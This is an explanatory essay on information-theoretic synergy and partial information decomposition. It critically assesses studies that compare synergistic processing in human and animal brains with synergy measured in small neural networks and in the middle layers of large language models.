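# Comparing brain dynamics with artificial neural networks: what findings about synergy support

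## What is compared, and what a comparison can claim

In information theory, synergy is information that several parts of a system carry together but none carries alone. Neuroscientists use it to describe how regions of the human brain interact, and researchers have begun to measure it in language models, the artificial neural networks behind chatbots. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) reported that language models develop a "synergistic core" in their middle layers, where components interact mainly through synergy, while components near the input and output mostly duplicate one another's information. They found this arrangement similar to that of the human brain, where synergy is high in association cortex (regions that combine signals from many sources and support abstract thought) and low in regions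 that handle sensation and movement.

If the measurements are correct, they might show that brains and language models work alike, so that a discovery about one is evidence about the other, or only that the two sets of recordings have similar statistical patterns. Deciding between these interpretations requires knowing what the researchers measured and how strong a conclusion that kind of similarity can support.

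### Information, redundancy and synergy

Mutual information is the standard measure of how much information one variable provides about another. Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing in static and dynamical Gaussian systems*, defines it as the average reduction in surprise at the outcome of X from learning Y, where the surprise of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and learning how a fair coin landed provides one bit. Mutual information is symmetric between X and Y and equals zero only when they are independent.

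A third variable makes matters harder. Let two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry information about a target Y; the sources might be two neurons and the target a stimulus that the animal sees. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, distinguished three ways in which the sources can contribute. Both may provide the same information (redundancy), one may provide information that the other lacks (unique information), or the combination may provide information that neither source has alone (synergy). Their framework, partial information decomposition (PID), ties these quantities to mutual information through three equations:

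I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂

Researchers can estimate every term on the left from data, but the right side has four unknowns, which three equations cannot determine. Subtracting the second and third equations from the first gives only synergy minus redundancy. If the result is positive, it proves that some synergy exists. If it is zero, synergy and redundancy are equal, but both could be absent or both could be large.

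The equations determine every term in two extreme cases. In the first, the sources are two fair coin tosses and the target is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Knowing one coin leaves the chance of a match at one half, so each source alone provides zero bits about the target. The two coins together determine the target, so they provide one bit. Since Williams and Beer allow no negative terms, redundancy and both unique terms must be zero, and the whole bit is synergy. In the second case, both sources and the target are copies of a single fair coin toss. Each source provides one bit and the pair still provides only one, so the whole bit must be redundancy.

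For most systems, the equations have more than one solution. For example, the target could record two independent coin flips, with each source holding the result of one. Each source then carries one bit about the target, and the pair carries two. The equations hold if each source has one bit of unique information, with no redundancy or synergy. They also hold with one bit of redundancy, one bit of synergy and no unique information, or with any mixture of the two solutions.

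Researchers therefore have to add a rule for computing redundancy, a redundancy function, from which the other three terms follow. A common choice is minimum mutual information (MMI), which equates redundancy with whatever the less informative source carries:

Red = min{ I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y) }

Barrett showed that several earlier definitions reduce to this formula when the variables are jointly Gaussian (bell-shaped, with linear relations between them) and the target is a single variable. Under MMI, the weaker source never has unique information, and synergy is the information it adds once the stronger source is known. For the two independent coins, MMI gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy, which is odd because the coins are unrelated. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches to PID, with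 no consensus on the best.

A system can also show synergy in this sense just by adding its inputs. If a target is the sum of two independent Gaussian sources and some noise, and each source has a correlation of 0.5 with the target, then by Barrett's formulas each source alone carries about 0.21 bits about the target and the two together carry 0.5. MMI then gives 0.21 bits of redundancy and 0.29 bits of synergy. Barrett traces the surplus of synergy over redundancy in such cases to the logarithm in Shannon's measure; the surplus disappears if information is measured as reduction in variance instead. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe synergy as a precise measure of whether a system synthesises its inputs into integrated representations, but in this example plain addition is enough to produce it.

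### Synergy over time

Brains and language models change from moment to moment, so it is natural to study how the present state of their parts bears on their next state. *Beyond integrated information* (Mediano, Rosas, Carhart-Harris and others, 2019) extended PID to this case as integrated information decomposition (ΦID). *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) gives the developed version. In a system of two parts, the present state can carry information about the future redundantly, uniquely in the first part, uniquely in the second, or synergistically. The next state can carry that information in the same four ways, which makes sixteen combinations. Only fifteen equations constrain them, so ΦID, like PID, needs one extra rule, and the 2025 paper uses an extension of MMI.

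The main brain and language-model studies rely on persistent synergy, information that is synergistic both before and after a time step. Mediano and colleagues illustrate it with two coins that land at random at every step, except that whether they match never changes. One coin alone is no help in predicting the next step, but both together provide one bit of information about it, namely whether the coins will match. Checking that prediction also requires looking at both coins.

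Older measures do not distinguish the synergy in this example from transfer between parts. In a second system from the same paper, the second coin takes on the previous value of the first. A widely used measure of integrated information, which subtracts what the parts predict about their own futures from what the whole predicts about its future, gives both systems a score of one bit. Under ΦID, the copying system contains only transfer from one part to the other and no synergy.

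For larger systems, researchers analyze pairs of components. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues average each component's persistent synergy and persistent redundancy over all the pairs that include it, rank the components on each measure, and subtract the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. The components with the highest differences form the synergistic core. Membership therefore depends on how a component compares with others in the same system, not on its absolute amount of synergy.

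### What the recordings contain

The human data come mostly from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), and the parts are brain regions. fMRI measures the firing of neurons indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of tissue become more active, blood flow there rises over the next few seconds and brings in more oxygen than the tissue uses, which changes the magnetic signal the scanner picks up. Researchers average this blood-oxygen (BOLD) signal over a region to get one number per scan, typically every one to three seconds. A region's time series is a delayed and smoothed summary of the activity of a very large number of cells.

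In language models, the part usually compared is an attention head. Most language models are transformers, networks that take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and process it through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. A head moves information between positions in the text. For the current token, it compares a query vector (a list of numbers) with key vectors from the tokens so far, and uses the results to compute a weighted average of the value vectors. The output is also a vector. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues kept only its magnitude, one number for each token as the model wrote a 100-token reply.

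The comparison starts from two tables of numbers, one of brain regions by scans and the other of attention heads by tokens. The same formulas apply to both, and to many other kinds of data. Mediano and colleagues, for example, analysed 1,053 datasets from biological, social, physical and artificial systems. Comparing a brain with a language model depends on this generality, but that generality also means that the two could have similar values on the measure while having very little else in common.

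The word "synergy" also has looser uses. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, call it an umbrella term in AI research, used for groups of AI agents that outperform independent agents and for people and AI systems that do better together than either does alone. A team can improve its score this way without any synergistic information, for instance because one member takes over work that another does badly. Some writers also use "synergy" when the brain signals of people who cooperate synchronise. In information terms, this is closer to the opposite of synergy, because perfectly synchronised parts can provide only redundant information, as Riedl and Rosas point out. The findings about brains and language models concern synergy only in the PID and ΦID sense.

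### Four claims of rising strength

Someone who compares a brain with an artificial network may claim that the two share a statistical pattern, a functional role, a mechanism or a mental property. Each of these claims is harder to establish than the one before it, and establishing one does not guarantee the next. For example, a person and a calculator can both add long numbers without using the same mechanism.

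Suppose the person raises a finger whenever a column produces a carry, and a light on the calculator happens to flicker at the same columns. Recordings of the finger and the light would have the same statistics. But she uses the finger to store the carry and starts to make mistakes if she can't use her hands, while covering the light doesn't affect the calculator's answers. The finger and the light share a pattern but differ in their functional role, which is what each contributes to turning the inputs into the right output.

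Considered as whole systems, the person and the calculator share a role because both take two numbers and return their sum. Their mechanisms differ, since she adds column by column in decimal, using sums she memorised at school, while an ordinary calculator uses logic gates to add in binary.

An engineer could reprogram the calculator to look up single-digit sums in a table and carry the tens. The person and the calculator would then share a mechanism at the level of steps, but not at the level of cells and transistors. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, warn that talk of function and mechanism is confusing until one specifies a level of analysis. The person may be bored, or anxious because the total is her rent, but the shared procedure gives us no reason to attribute either feeling to the calculator. Functionalists,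 philosophers who hold that having a mind is a matter of having the right organisation, can accept this too, since an addition routine is a tiny part of the organisation they mean.

Measurements of synergy are direct evidence about whether brains and artificial networks share a pattern, but they cannot by themselves establish a shared mechanism. Most PID measures depend only on the joint probabilities of the variables, and Liardi and colleagues note that different mechanisms can produce equivalent probability distributions, so no purely statistical analysis can tell those mechanisms apart. To show a functional role, researchers have to intervene in the system. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did this in their models and found that damage to synergistic components did more harm than damage to others. That result concerns what the components do in a language model, and showing a shared role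 would require comparable evidence from the brain. Their conclusion that synergistic processing is "a fundamental property of intelligence" goes well beyond a shared pattern and needs further argument.

### Arguing from a shared feature to a further one

The further argument is usually one from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form: two systems are alike in some known respects, and the first has a further feature, so the second has that feature too, or something like it. Here, the premises are that brains and language models both show most synergy in the stages furthest from input and output, and that in the brain those stages support flexible thought. The conclusion is that the middle layers of a language model support something like flexible thought. The premises can't make this conclusion certain, so the question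 is how strongly they support it.

Counting the resemblances between two things does not show whether they share a further property. In 1785 Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, take light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it not unreasonable that they too might have inhabitants. His list is accurate, but little on it explains why the Earth has life. The encyclopedia gives a more extreme case. "Has the same colour as", among swans, obeys exactly the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to infer that congruent line segments do.

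A purely mathematical match can still be valuable. The voltage drop along a wire equals the current times a constant resistance, and the pressure drop along a pipe, for an ideal fluid, equals the flow times a constant. The same equation governs how both systems behave, so a person who knows it can reason from pipes to wires. The swan analogy has no such connection between the shared feature and the inferred one. For synergy, such a connection would be a reason to think that the measured pattern helps produce flexible thought in brains, rather than merely occurring in the same places.

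The philosopher Mary Hesse set two conditions for inferring that a feature of one system is also present in another that resembles it. The shared features must be causally related to the further feature in the system where both are known, and the two systems must not be known to differ in anything essential to that relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the causal condition as too strict, because a strong correlation can sometimes be enough without a known cause. For example, Benjamin Franklin listed many properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and from these he predicted that metal points would attract lightning, although he had no causal account of why points attract electricity. He also called for an experiment to test the prediction.

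The resemblance should be hard to explain in any other way. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds with a chemical structure like morphine's, and one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He conjectured that meperidine would also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then on people confirmed it. The curled tails would have been weak evidence if many kinds of drug caused them. Nineteenth-century physicists were less successful when they compared atoms with tuning forks, because both emit particular frequencies, and searched the spectra of light for harmonic patterns. The frequencies were real, but quantum theory later explained them entirely differently.

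A concentration of synergy in middle layers could likewise have an ordinary explanation. Heads near the input might look redundant because they all respond to the same words, and reducing each head to one number might create differences that the full vectors do not have. Researchers can test such alternatives with null models, which preserve some properties of the data and randomise the rest. If the pattern also appears in the null model, the preserved properties are enough to produce it, and brain-like processing is not needed to explain it.

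Guest and Martin add that if a model works as the brain does, its activity should correlate with brain data, but a correlation doesn't prove that the model works as the brain does. Inferring that it does is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. They give the example of two mantelpiece clocks that look identical from outside, one with gears inside and the other with a microchip. Both tell the time, but nobody can learn how the gears work by opening the clock with the chip. Guest and Martin also find that researchers treat good correlations as a sign of likeness but seldom treat failures as a sign of difference. For example, image-recognition networks can label an obvious panda a gibbon after changes to the picture that no human notices. Researchers more often respond by proposing to modify the network or its training than by concluding that the networks are unlike human vision.

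Science is not deduction, so a successful prediction can support a hypothesis without proving it. Guest and Martin themselves say that they do not advocate deductive rules for inductive problems. But the support can be very small. If nine in ten networks that work like brains would show a synergistic middle, and eight in ten networks that work quite differently would too, then someone who gave even odds that a network works like a brain should move only to about 53 per cent after the finding. If only one in ten of the different networks would show it, they should move to 90 per cent.

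Artificial networks can still be useful models of the brain. *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses* (Golan, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) defends them because they perform visual tasks and generate testable predictions for arbitrary inputs. A researcher who suspects that a correlation is easy to obtain can therefore look for inputs on which a brain-like model and its rivals predict different responses, and record how the brain responds to those inputs.

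## Synergy measured in human and animal brains

The claim that synergy is highest in human association cortex rests mainly on scans of people lying still with no task. In *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (2022), Luppi, Mediano and colleagues analysed fMRI recordings of 100 unrelated adults, aged 29 on average, from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. Each recording lasted about 15 minutes, with one scan every 0.72 seconds. Researchers have since applied related measures to anaesthetised people and animals, patients with brain injuries and people with Alzheimer's disease.

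### A map of the resting brain

Luppi and colleagues divided each brain into 232 regions, 200 in the cortex and 32 below it. They used ΦID with the MMI rule to estimate persistent synergy and persistent redundancy for each of the 26,796 pairs of regions. After averaging over participants, they ordered the regions by the difference between each region's synergy and redundancy ranks, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues later did with attention heads.

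Regions that handle touch, movement and most of vision ranked higher on redundancy. Those that ranked higher on synergy were mostly in association cortex. Many belonged to the default mode network, which is active when people remember or think about others, or to the fronto-parietal control network, which is active in demanding tasks. Redundancy resembled functional connectivity, the correlation between two regions' signals that most fMRI studies report. Across pairs of regions, functional connectivity had an average correlation of 0.62 with redundancy and −0.29 with synergy, so the synergy map contains information that the usual analysis does not capture.

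Some of the differences behind the ranks are small. Pairs of regions within the same network had an average synergy of 2.41, and pairs from different networks 2.47, a gap of about 2 per cent. Average redundancy differed far more, at 0.087 within networks and 0.026 between them. Even within networks, synergy was about 28 times redundancy, and Luppi and colleagues caution that a sensory region is "redundant" only relative to the rest of the brain. They also tested these averages as if the 53,592 connections were separate data points. That total counts every pair twice, and each region takes part in 231 pairs, so the sizes of the differences are a better guide than the p-values.

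The same caution applies to their results on networks. Treating the regions as nodes and the synergy between them as links, Luppi and colleagues computed global efficiency, which is high when short routes of strong links connect every pair of nodes. It was 2.47 for synergy and 0.07 for redundancy. But if all the direct links are about equally strong, efficiency equals their average strength, and the average synergy between two regions was about 2.46. Modularity, the degree to which a network falls into separate clusters, was 0.003 for synergy and 0.29 for redundancy. When links are nearly uniform, few distinct clusters can form. The results show that redundancy follows the brain's known divisions and that synergy hardly does, but the high efficiency is not a separate finding about how the brain routes synergistic information.

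*Information Transfer in the Brain Is Synergistic*, a short conference paper by Dohnány, Luppi and colleagues (2025), found a similar dominance of synergy using a different redundancy function and data from 1,003 people in the same project. It analysed transfer entropy, which measures how much one region's present state improves a prediction of another region's future beyond what the second region's own present state already provides. Some of this improvement may be the same whatever state the second region is in. The rest depends on that state and counts as synergy, which made up more than 99 per cent of the total. Incoming synergy dominated in higher-order regions, and outgoing synergy in some sensory and motor regions. However, if nearly all transfer is synergistic, sensory and association cortex can differ in the amount and direction of the information they exchange, but hardly in its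 kind.

Synergy between two regions does not prove that they exchange signals. Neuroskeptic (2020), in *The "Synergistic Core" of the Human Brain?*, a blog post on the preprint of the 2022 study, illustrated synergy with two moving balls, whose collision nobody can predict from the path of one ball alone. Neuroskeptic pointed out that two regions could show synergy merely because both receive signals from other areas that do interact. Similarly, if two cameras each follow one ball and show it on a separate screen, the screens have the same synergy as the balls, but nothing passes between them.

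Luppi and colleagues describe synergy as a rigorous measure of how brain regions influence each other's activity, which is a stronger claim than an analysis of pairs of regions can support. Neuroskeptic suggested analysing more than two regions at once, which Luppi and colleagues leave to future research in the published study.

### Matches with other maps of the brain

To relate the map to brain function, Luppi and colleagues used NeuroSynth, a database that links terms in thousands of published fMRI studies to the brain locations those studies report. They divided their ranking into twenty bands and checked how strongly each band was associated with 24 topics. The most redundant bands were most strongly associated with hearing, vision and motion, and the most synergistic with social cognition, memory and cognitive control.

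The comparison matches locations in the brain. It does not show that synergy rises when people remember a list or solve a problem, because nobody in the 100 recordings had been given such a task. Other researchers had already made the same kind of comparison using maps of quite different measures, including how loosely a region's activity follows its anatomical wiring. Any measure that separates association cortex from sensory cortex should give a similar result.

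Luppi and colleagues then compared the map with the brain's biology, using data from other people. Brain maps are smooth because neighbouring regions tend to resemble each other, and two smooth maps can correlate strongly by chance. Similarly, temperature and house prices both change from north to south in many countries, so a correlation between them across towns would be weak evidence that one affects the other. A spin test checks for this by projecting one map onto a sphere, rotating it randomly thousands of times, and counting how often the rotated map matches the other map as well as the original does. The table gives four of the comparisons.

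| Compared with the synergy ranking | Source of the data | Match | After the spin test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of 20,647 genes | Six donated brains | Two gene patterns explain 30% of the variation | p = 0.027 |
| Sugar use beyond what oxygen use predicts | 33 adults | Correlation 0.40 | p = 0.013 |
| Density of synapses | 15 adults, aged 68 on average | Positive correlation | Only a trend |
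| Diversity of receptors for chemical signals | Three donors | Correlation 0.54 | Not applicable with only 39 areas |

The synapse result does not support the paper's statement that synaptic density "predicts regional prevalence of synergy", since the correlation was not significant once the test allowed for smoothness. The other matches are better supported, but they do not independently confirm one another, because many properties of the cortex change together from sensory to association areas. A map that matches one of these properties will probably match several. The spin test does not remove this problem, because it shows only whether two maps match better than chance, not why they match.

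Luppi and colleagues examined genes that are especially active in the brain and lie in stretches of DNA that changed unusually fast in the human lineage. Across 57 regions of the left hemisphere, the synergy ranking correlated with the activity of these genes (confidence interval 0.11 to 0.57). It also correlated with the activity of fast-changing genes that are not especially active in the brain (0.01 to 0.50). Because these intervals overlap so much, the data provide little evidence that the correlation is specific to brain genes.

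Luppi and colleagues ran three tests with artificial data, and the results make it harder to dismiss the map as a by-product. They shuffled the synergy values among pairs of regions, and they replaced the synergy ranks with random ranks that had the same negative correlation with redundancy. They also scrambled the timing of each region's signal in a way that kept its smoothness over time but removed its relations with other regions. None of these substitutes reproduced the map's matches with other features of the cortex. The second test is especially useful because redundancy varies much more than synergy and so might have produced the whole pattern.

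### Humans compared with macaques

If synergy supports complex thought, we might expect humans to have more of it than other primates. Luppi and colleagues tested this by comparing humans with ten awake macaques, which were scanned over 19 sessions. They divided the human brain into 83 regions and the macaque brain into 82. Synergy made up 93.7 per cent of the total information in humans and 90.1 per cent in macaques. This gap of 3.6 percentage points amounts to nearly five standard deviations, because the values varied little within each species. Redundancy made up about 1 per cent in both.

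The macaque map broadly resembled the human one except in prefrontal cortex, which was among the most synergistic parts of the human brain but leaned towards redundancy in macaques. Luppi and colleagues also compared brain anatomy in 29 chimpanzees and 30 humans. Regions that are larger in humans than in chimpanzees tended to rank higher on synergy (confidence interval for the correlation 0.15 to 0.48). They did not measure synergy in chimpanzees, so this correlation again relates human synergy to a different property, in this case the difference in region size between the species.

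The two species were also scanned under different conditions. The macaques sat upright with their heads held still, in a different scanner that took one image every 2.6 seconds, compared with every 0.72 seconds for the humans. To account for the difference in timing, Luppi and colleagues fitted a computer model to the human data and simulated scans at the slower rate. The simulated human scans still had a higher share of synergy than the real macaque scans, although they now had a slightly higher share of redundancy as well. The difference in synergy also remained when the researchers filtered the human and macaque signals identically, and when they kept only the 28 people whose overall functional connectivity fell within the macaques' range.

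These checks make a purely technical explanation less likely, but they do not account for brain size. With about 80 regions in each species, a human region contains far more tissue than a macaque one, and averaging over more tissue can change a signal's statistics. A comparison of two species also cannot link synergy to intelligence in particular, because humans and macaques differ in many other ways.

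### Anaesthesia and brain injury

Comparing one brain in different states avoids most of the problems of comparing species. In *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* (2024), Luppi, Mediano and colleagues studied 15 healthy volunteers awake, under the anaesthetic propofol and during recovery, and 22 patients with chronic disorders of consciousness after severe brain injury. They first used the 100 resting recordings to choose the regions of interest, this time dividing the brain into 454 parts.

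The researchers distinguished two types of high-synergy region by their links to the rest of the brain. "Gateways" have synergistic links spread over many networks, and most of them lay in the default mode network. "Broadcasters" have redundant links spread over many networks, and most lay in the executive control network, especially on the side of the frontal lobe. The names come from a theory in which a central workspace gathers information and sends it out. But the links have no direction, so the data cannot show that information enters at a gateway or leaves from a broadcaster.

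The high-synergy regions integrated less information when the volunteers were under propofol, and integration returned when they recovered. Integration was also lower in the patients. Propofol leaves the anatomy intact, and the patients had injuries but no anaesthetic, so a change found in both groups is unlikely to come from the drug alone or the damage alone. *eLife*, which published the paper, rated the findings important and the evidence convincing.

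In *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to other drugs and mammals. They used scans of 15 people given sevoflurane, five macaques, four marmosets (12 scans each per condition), and 43 mice. The animals received six anaesthetic regimes between them. Integrated information fell in all four species and with every regime except the combination of medetomidine and isoflurane in mice. Those mice were also anaesthetised, so a measurable fall does not accompany every loss of responsiveness, though the researchers could have missed a small effect with 14 treated mice and 10 awake ones.

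The quantity that fell in this study was integrated information, not persistent synergy. Luppi and colleagues used the older whole-minus-parts measure, corrected so that it no longer subtracts shared information twice. Like the original, the corrected measure counts plain transfer between regions, as in the copying coin example, along with synergy. The loss of integration across mammals could therefore reflect weaker transfer between regions.

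The researchers also stimulated the central thalamus in macaques, a structure deep in the brain with connections to much of the cortex, while the anaesthetic was still flowing. The animals woke, and integrated information rose again. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of drugged and undrugged brains, because the drug was present throughout, so it cannot by itself explain the low values.

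But the stimulation changed wakefulness and integration together, as the anaesthetics had, and a shared cause could explain both changes without either causing the other. Anaesthesia alters activity across the whole brain, along with breathing, heart rate and the tension of blood vessels. Synergy would fall whether it supported consciousness or was just one of many things that depend on an active cortex. The scans also track responsiveness more directly than experience, since an unresponsive animal cannot report whether it is dreaming.

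### Alzheimer's disease

In the preprint *Synergistic and redundant information dynamics are modulated by Alzheimer's disease*, Down, Huntley and colleagues (2026) applied the 2022 method to a much larger clinical sample: 568 people with normal cognition, 369 with mild cognitive impairment and 181 with dementia presumed to be due to Alzheimer's disease. The patients with dementia had lower synergy across the whole brain than the people with normal cognition. They also had higher redundancy in many regions, particularly in the executive and default mode networks. When Down and colleagues regrouped the participants by their scores on a standard cognitive test, low scorers differed from high scorers in a similar way. This result is not independent of the first, because the same people took part and dementia lowers test scores.

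Redundancy was lower in people with mild impairment than in those with normal cognition, and then higher in those with dementia. Down and colleagues suggest that the early drop may reflect the brain compensating for damage. Following the same people over time could test this, but they used only one scan per person, so the group with mild impairment may not represent a stage that the people with dementia went through.

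The researchers adjusted for age, sex, years of education and the volume inside the skull, and they checked their results with a second redundancy function. Alzheimer's disease also shrinks the cortex, which skull volume does not measure. A region with less tissue may produce a noisier average signal. This would make the signal's future harder to predict and could lower synergy even if the remaining neurons interact as before.

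### Head movement and blood flow

Even small head movements alter the fMRI signal in many regions at once. The regions then carry some of the same information, so movement would tend to raise redundancy. The effect matters most when one group moves more than another. If patients with dementia found it harder to lie still, movement could shift their results in the direction that Down and colleagues found. In anaesthesia studies, the awake scans are likely to contain more movement.

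In their 2022 study, Luppi and colleagues estimated head position at every scan and removed the part of the signal that varied with head position or its rate of change. They also removed signals shared with white matter and the fluid around the brain, where fluctuations are unlikely to come from neurons. Down and colleagues used the same approach, which reduces the effect of movement but removes only what the estimates capture. The 2022 study also kept every data point, including any recorded during large movements.

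Blood flow is a harder problem, because fMRI detects neural activity only through it. Blood vessels respond differently across regions, so two regions whose neurons fire in the same way can produce signals with different shapes and timing. Luppi and colleagues used deconvolution, which estimates each region's blood response and works back to the underlying neural activity. The map looked much the same with and without this step, and also when they reduced each signal to high and low values, so the pattern doesn't depend on one processing choice. It could still partly reflect differences between blood vessels that the estimate failed to remove.

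The signals also change slowly. The researchers kept only fluctuations that take about 11 seconds or longer, while the scans are less than a second apart, so each scan closely resembles the next. Much of the information that a region's present activity carries about its future comes from this smoothness. The scrambled signals were just as smooth but did not reproduce the map's matches, so smoothness does not explain where synergy ranks high. It may help explain why the total is so large. Whether the formula itself adds to that total is a separate question.

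A modelling study suggests another way that blood flow could affect measured synergy. In *Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation*, Luppi, Sanz Perl and colleagues (2026) simulated human, macaque and mouse brains as networks of oscillators joined along known anatomical connections. In one version, all connections were cooperative, so activity in one region raised activity in the regions it reached. In the other, connections could also be competitive, so activity in one region could lower activity in another. The version that allowed competition matched human functional connectivity much better, with a correlation of 0.74 against 0.51, and its activity was more synergistic.

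Competition between regions may therefore be a source of synergy, and researchers could look for it in real brains. But Luppi and colleagues note that a competitive connection in the model does not necessarily mean that neurons suppress one another. It could also arise from conduction delays, or from the separate contributions of blood volume and blood flow to the scanner's signal, in which case part of the synergy would come from the blood vessels.

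### Information about a sound

Electrodes on the surface of the brain record electrical activity directly, without relying on the blood signal, and capture changes within milliseconds. Gelens, Äijälä and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed representations of prediction error signals across the cortical hierarchy are synergistic*, used them in five awake marmosets that were listening to tones. Three animals heard runs of 3, 5 or 11 identical tones, each run at a new pitch, so that the first tone of a run was unexpected. The other two heard groups of five tones in which the last tone either matched the first four or differed from them. The researchers then calculated how much information the recordings contained about whether a tone was expected or deviant.

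Their measure, co-information, equals redundancy minus synergy. PID's equations determine this difference without a redundancy function. A negative value means that the two signals carry more synergy than redundancy about the tone.

Gelens and colleagues found synergy between auditory and frontal cortex. They also found it within auditory cortex, which is low in the hierarchy, where one would expect redundancy based on the fMRI map. In the first task, the early and late parts of the voltage response at a single auditory site were synergistic roughly 140 to 300 milliseconds after the tone. They also found redundancy at auditory sites in that task. High-frequency power, which reflects the firing of nearby neurons, carried mostly the same information from one moment to the next.

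These findings do not contradict the resting-state map, because the two methods measure information about different targets. In the marmosets, the target was a property of the outside world that the experimenters controlled, while in the fMRI studies, which used no stimulus, it was the future of the same two regions. Two regions could jointly predict their own next state without carrying information about any sound, or carry information about a sound without predicting their next state. The sources differ too, since some of the marmoset results concern two moments at one electrode rather than two places. Gelens and colleagues also selected electrodes that responded to deviant tones, so they did not rank the cortex by synergy as the fMRI studies did.

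High synergy about a stimulus in a sensory area does not prove that the area combines different pieces of evidence, because synergy can also arise when two readings share noise. Suppose the voltage at an electrode drifts up and down for reasons unrelated to the tones. A high late reading could then mean either a deviant tone or an upward drift. An early reading that carries no information about the tone still shows the level of the drift, so subtracting it from the late reading makes the tone's effect clearer. The two readings together therefore provide information about the tone that neither provides alone, even though the tone affects only the late one.

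Gelens and colleagues simulated a network of six auditory and frontal areas, wired according to marmoset anatomy, and changed its connections to find out what could produce synergy between distant areas. Synergy between the auditory and frontal parts required strong long-range connections in both directions. They showed this causally only in the simulation, so it remains a prediction about the animals.

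A region's high synergy rank at rest does not show that it combines information about the world during a task. Neuroskeptic asked in 2020 whether a demanding task increases synergy. To answer that, researchers would need to record the same brains at rest and during a task, and measure both synergy about the task and synergy about the brain's own future.

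## Synergy measured and disrupted in artificial networks

In an artificial network, unlike a human brain, researchers can record every unit exactly, decide what the network learns, switch off any part of it and start again from an intact copy. They can therefore test what synergistic units contribute, which they cannot learn from scanning a resting brain. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024) did this with very small networks in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, the precursor of the work on language models.

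### Networks of ten or twenty neurons

Most of these networks had two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) of ten neurons each. The researchers measured ordinary PID synergy, not persistent synergy. The sources were two neurons in one layer, and the target was the whole next layer. They averaged over pairs and divided by the total information, so their results are shares of that total.

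The simplest networks received two binary inputs and learned one of two tasks. In the copy task, the network outputs the first input regardless of the second. In the exclusive-or task, it outputs whether the inputs differ, which requires both. After training, Proca and colleagues removed neurons one by one, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. Removing the most synergistic neurons first did more damage, especially in the exclusive-or networks.

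Some networks were trained with dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step so that the network cannot rely on any single one. Redundancy in the hidden layers rose on both tasks. Copy networks trained with dropout kept working until they had lost more than half of their neurons, even when the most synergistic neurons were removed first. Exclusive-or networks still failed quickly when they lost synergistic neurons, though they tolerated the loss of other neurons much better.

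Proca and colleagues offer three explanations, which their experiments do not separate. Synergistic neurons may encode more information between them, the task may require that information to combine its inputs, or synergy may be easy to destroy, because damage to one neuron disrupts any information it holds jointly with others. Unused neurons could also explain part of the gap between the most and least synergistic neurons. Exclusive-or does not require twenty neurons, and training can leave some that never respond to any input. Such a neuron has zero synergy with every other neuron, and removing it does not affect performance.

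The next experiments varied what the networks had to learn. In a simulated three-dimensional arena, an agent had to move forwards or backwards to reach a reward, and the types of barrier around it determined the correct direction. Some agents learned an exclusive-or rule for two barriers and were then trained on a version with three. Their synergy rose, although they never fully mastered the new task. Other agents were trained in arenas where the reward was further away. They learned all of these tasks, but their synergy did not rise. In this experiment, synergy increased when the agents had an additional source of information, but not when they only had an additional task.

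Proca and colleagues found something similar in recurrent networks, which feed their own previous state back in as an input. These networks learned pairs of tasks in which they chose the stronger of two signals. When the two tasks used different inputs, networks that alternated between them during training solved both and had more synergy than networks that learned them one after the other and partly forgot the first. When both tasks used the same inputs, the training order made little difference to synergy or accuracy.

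These results support a link between synergy and combining inputs more strongly than they support the paper's broader conclusion, which links synergy to flexible, general-purpose learning. A network that has to handle two sets of inputs uses more of its input than a network that handles one, and this alone could raise synergy. The "modalities" in the title are separate blocks of numbers, not senses like sight and sound.

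The study gives little reason to expect synergy to peak in middle layers. In both the logic tasks and the arena, synergy was highest between the input and the first hidden layer. Proca and colleagues call this comparison preliminary because they did not control for differences in layer size. The networks also had only two hidden layers, so they hardly had middle layers to compare. The middle-layer peak in language models was therefore a new observation.

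### The middle layers of language models

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues studied models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 families. They wrote sixty prompts, ten in each of six categories that they ordered by cognitive complexity. The categories were grammar correction, parts of speech, simple arithmetic, common sense, imaginative writing and emotional situations. In one prompt the model has to correct "He go to school every day", and in another it has to invent a sport for Mars.

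For each attention head, the researchers recorded only the length (L2 norm) of its output vector at each token. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) both have length 5, so the recording shows how strongly a head acts at each token but not the direction of its output. In DeepSeek, they instead recorded experts, which are small subnetworks within a layer. The model sends each token to only a few of them.

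They then ran ΦID on every pair of components. As Riedl and Rosas point out, this measures only synergy between two components at a time. Suppose three coins land at random at every step, except that the number of tails always stays even or always stays odd. The three coins together provide one bit of information about the next step, but no pair of them provides any. A pairwise analysis would not detect an arrangement like this among three attention heads.

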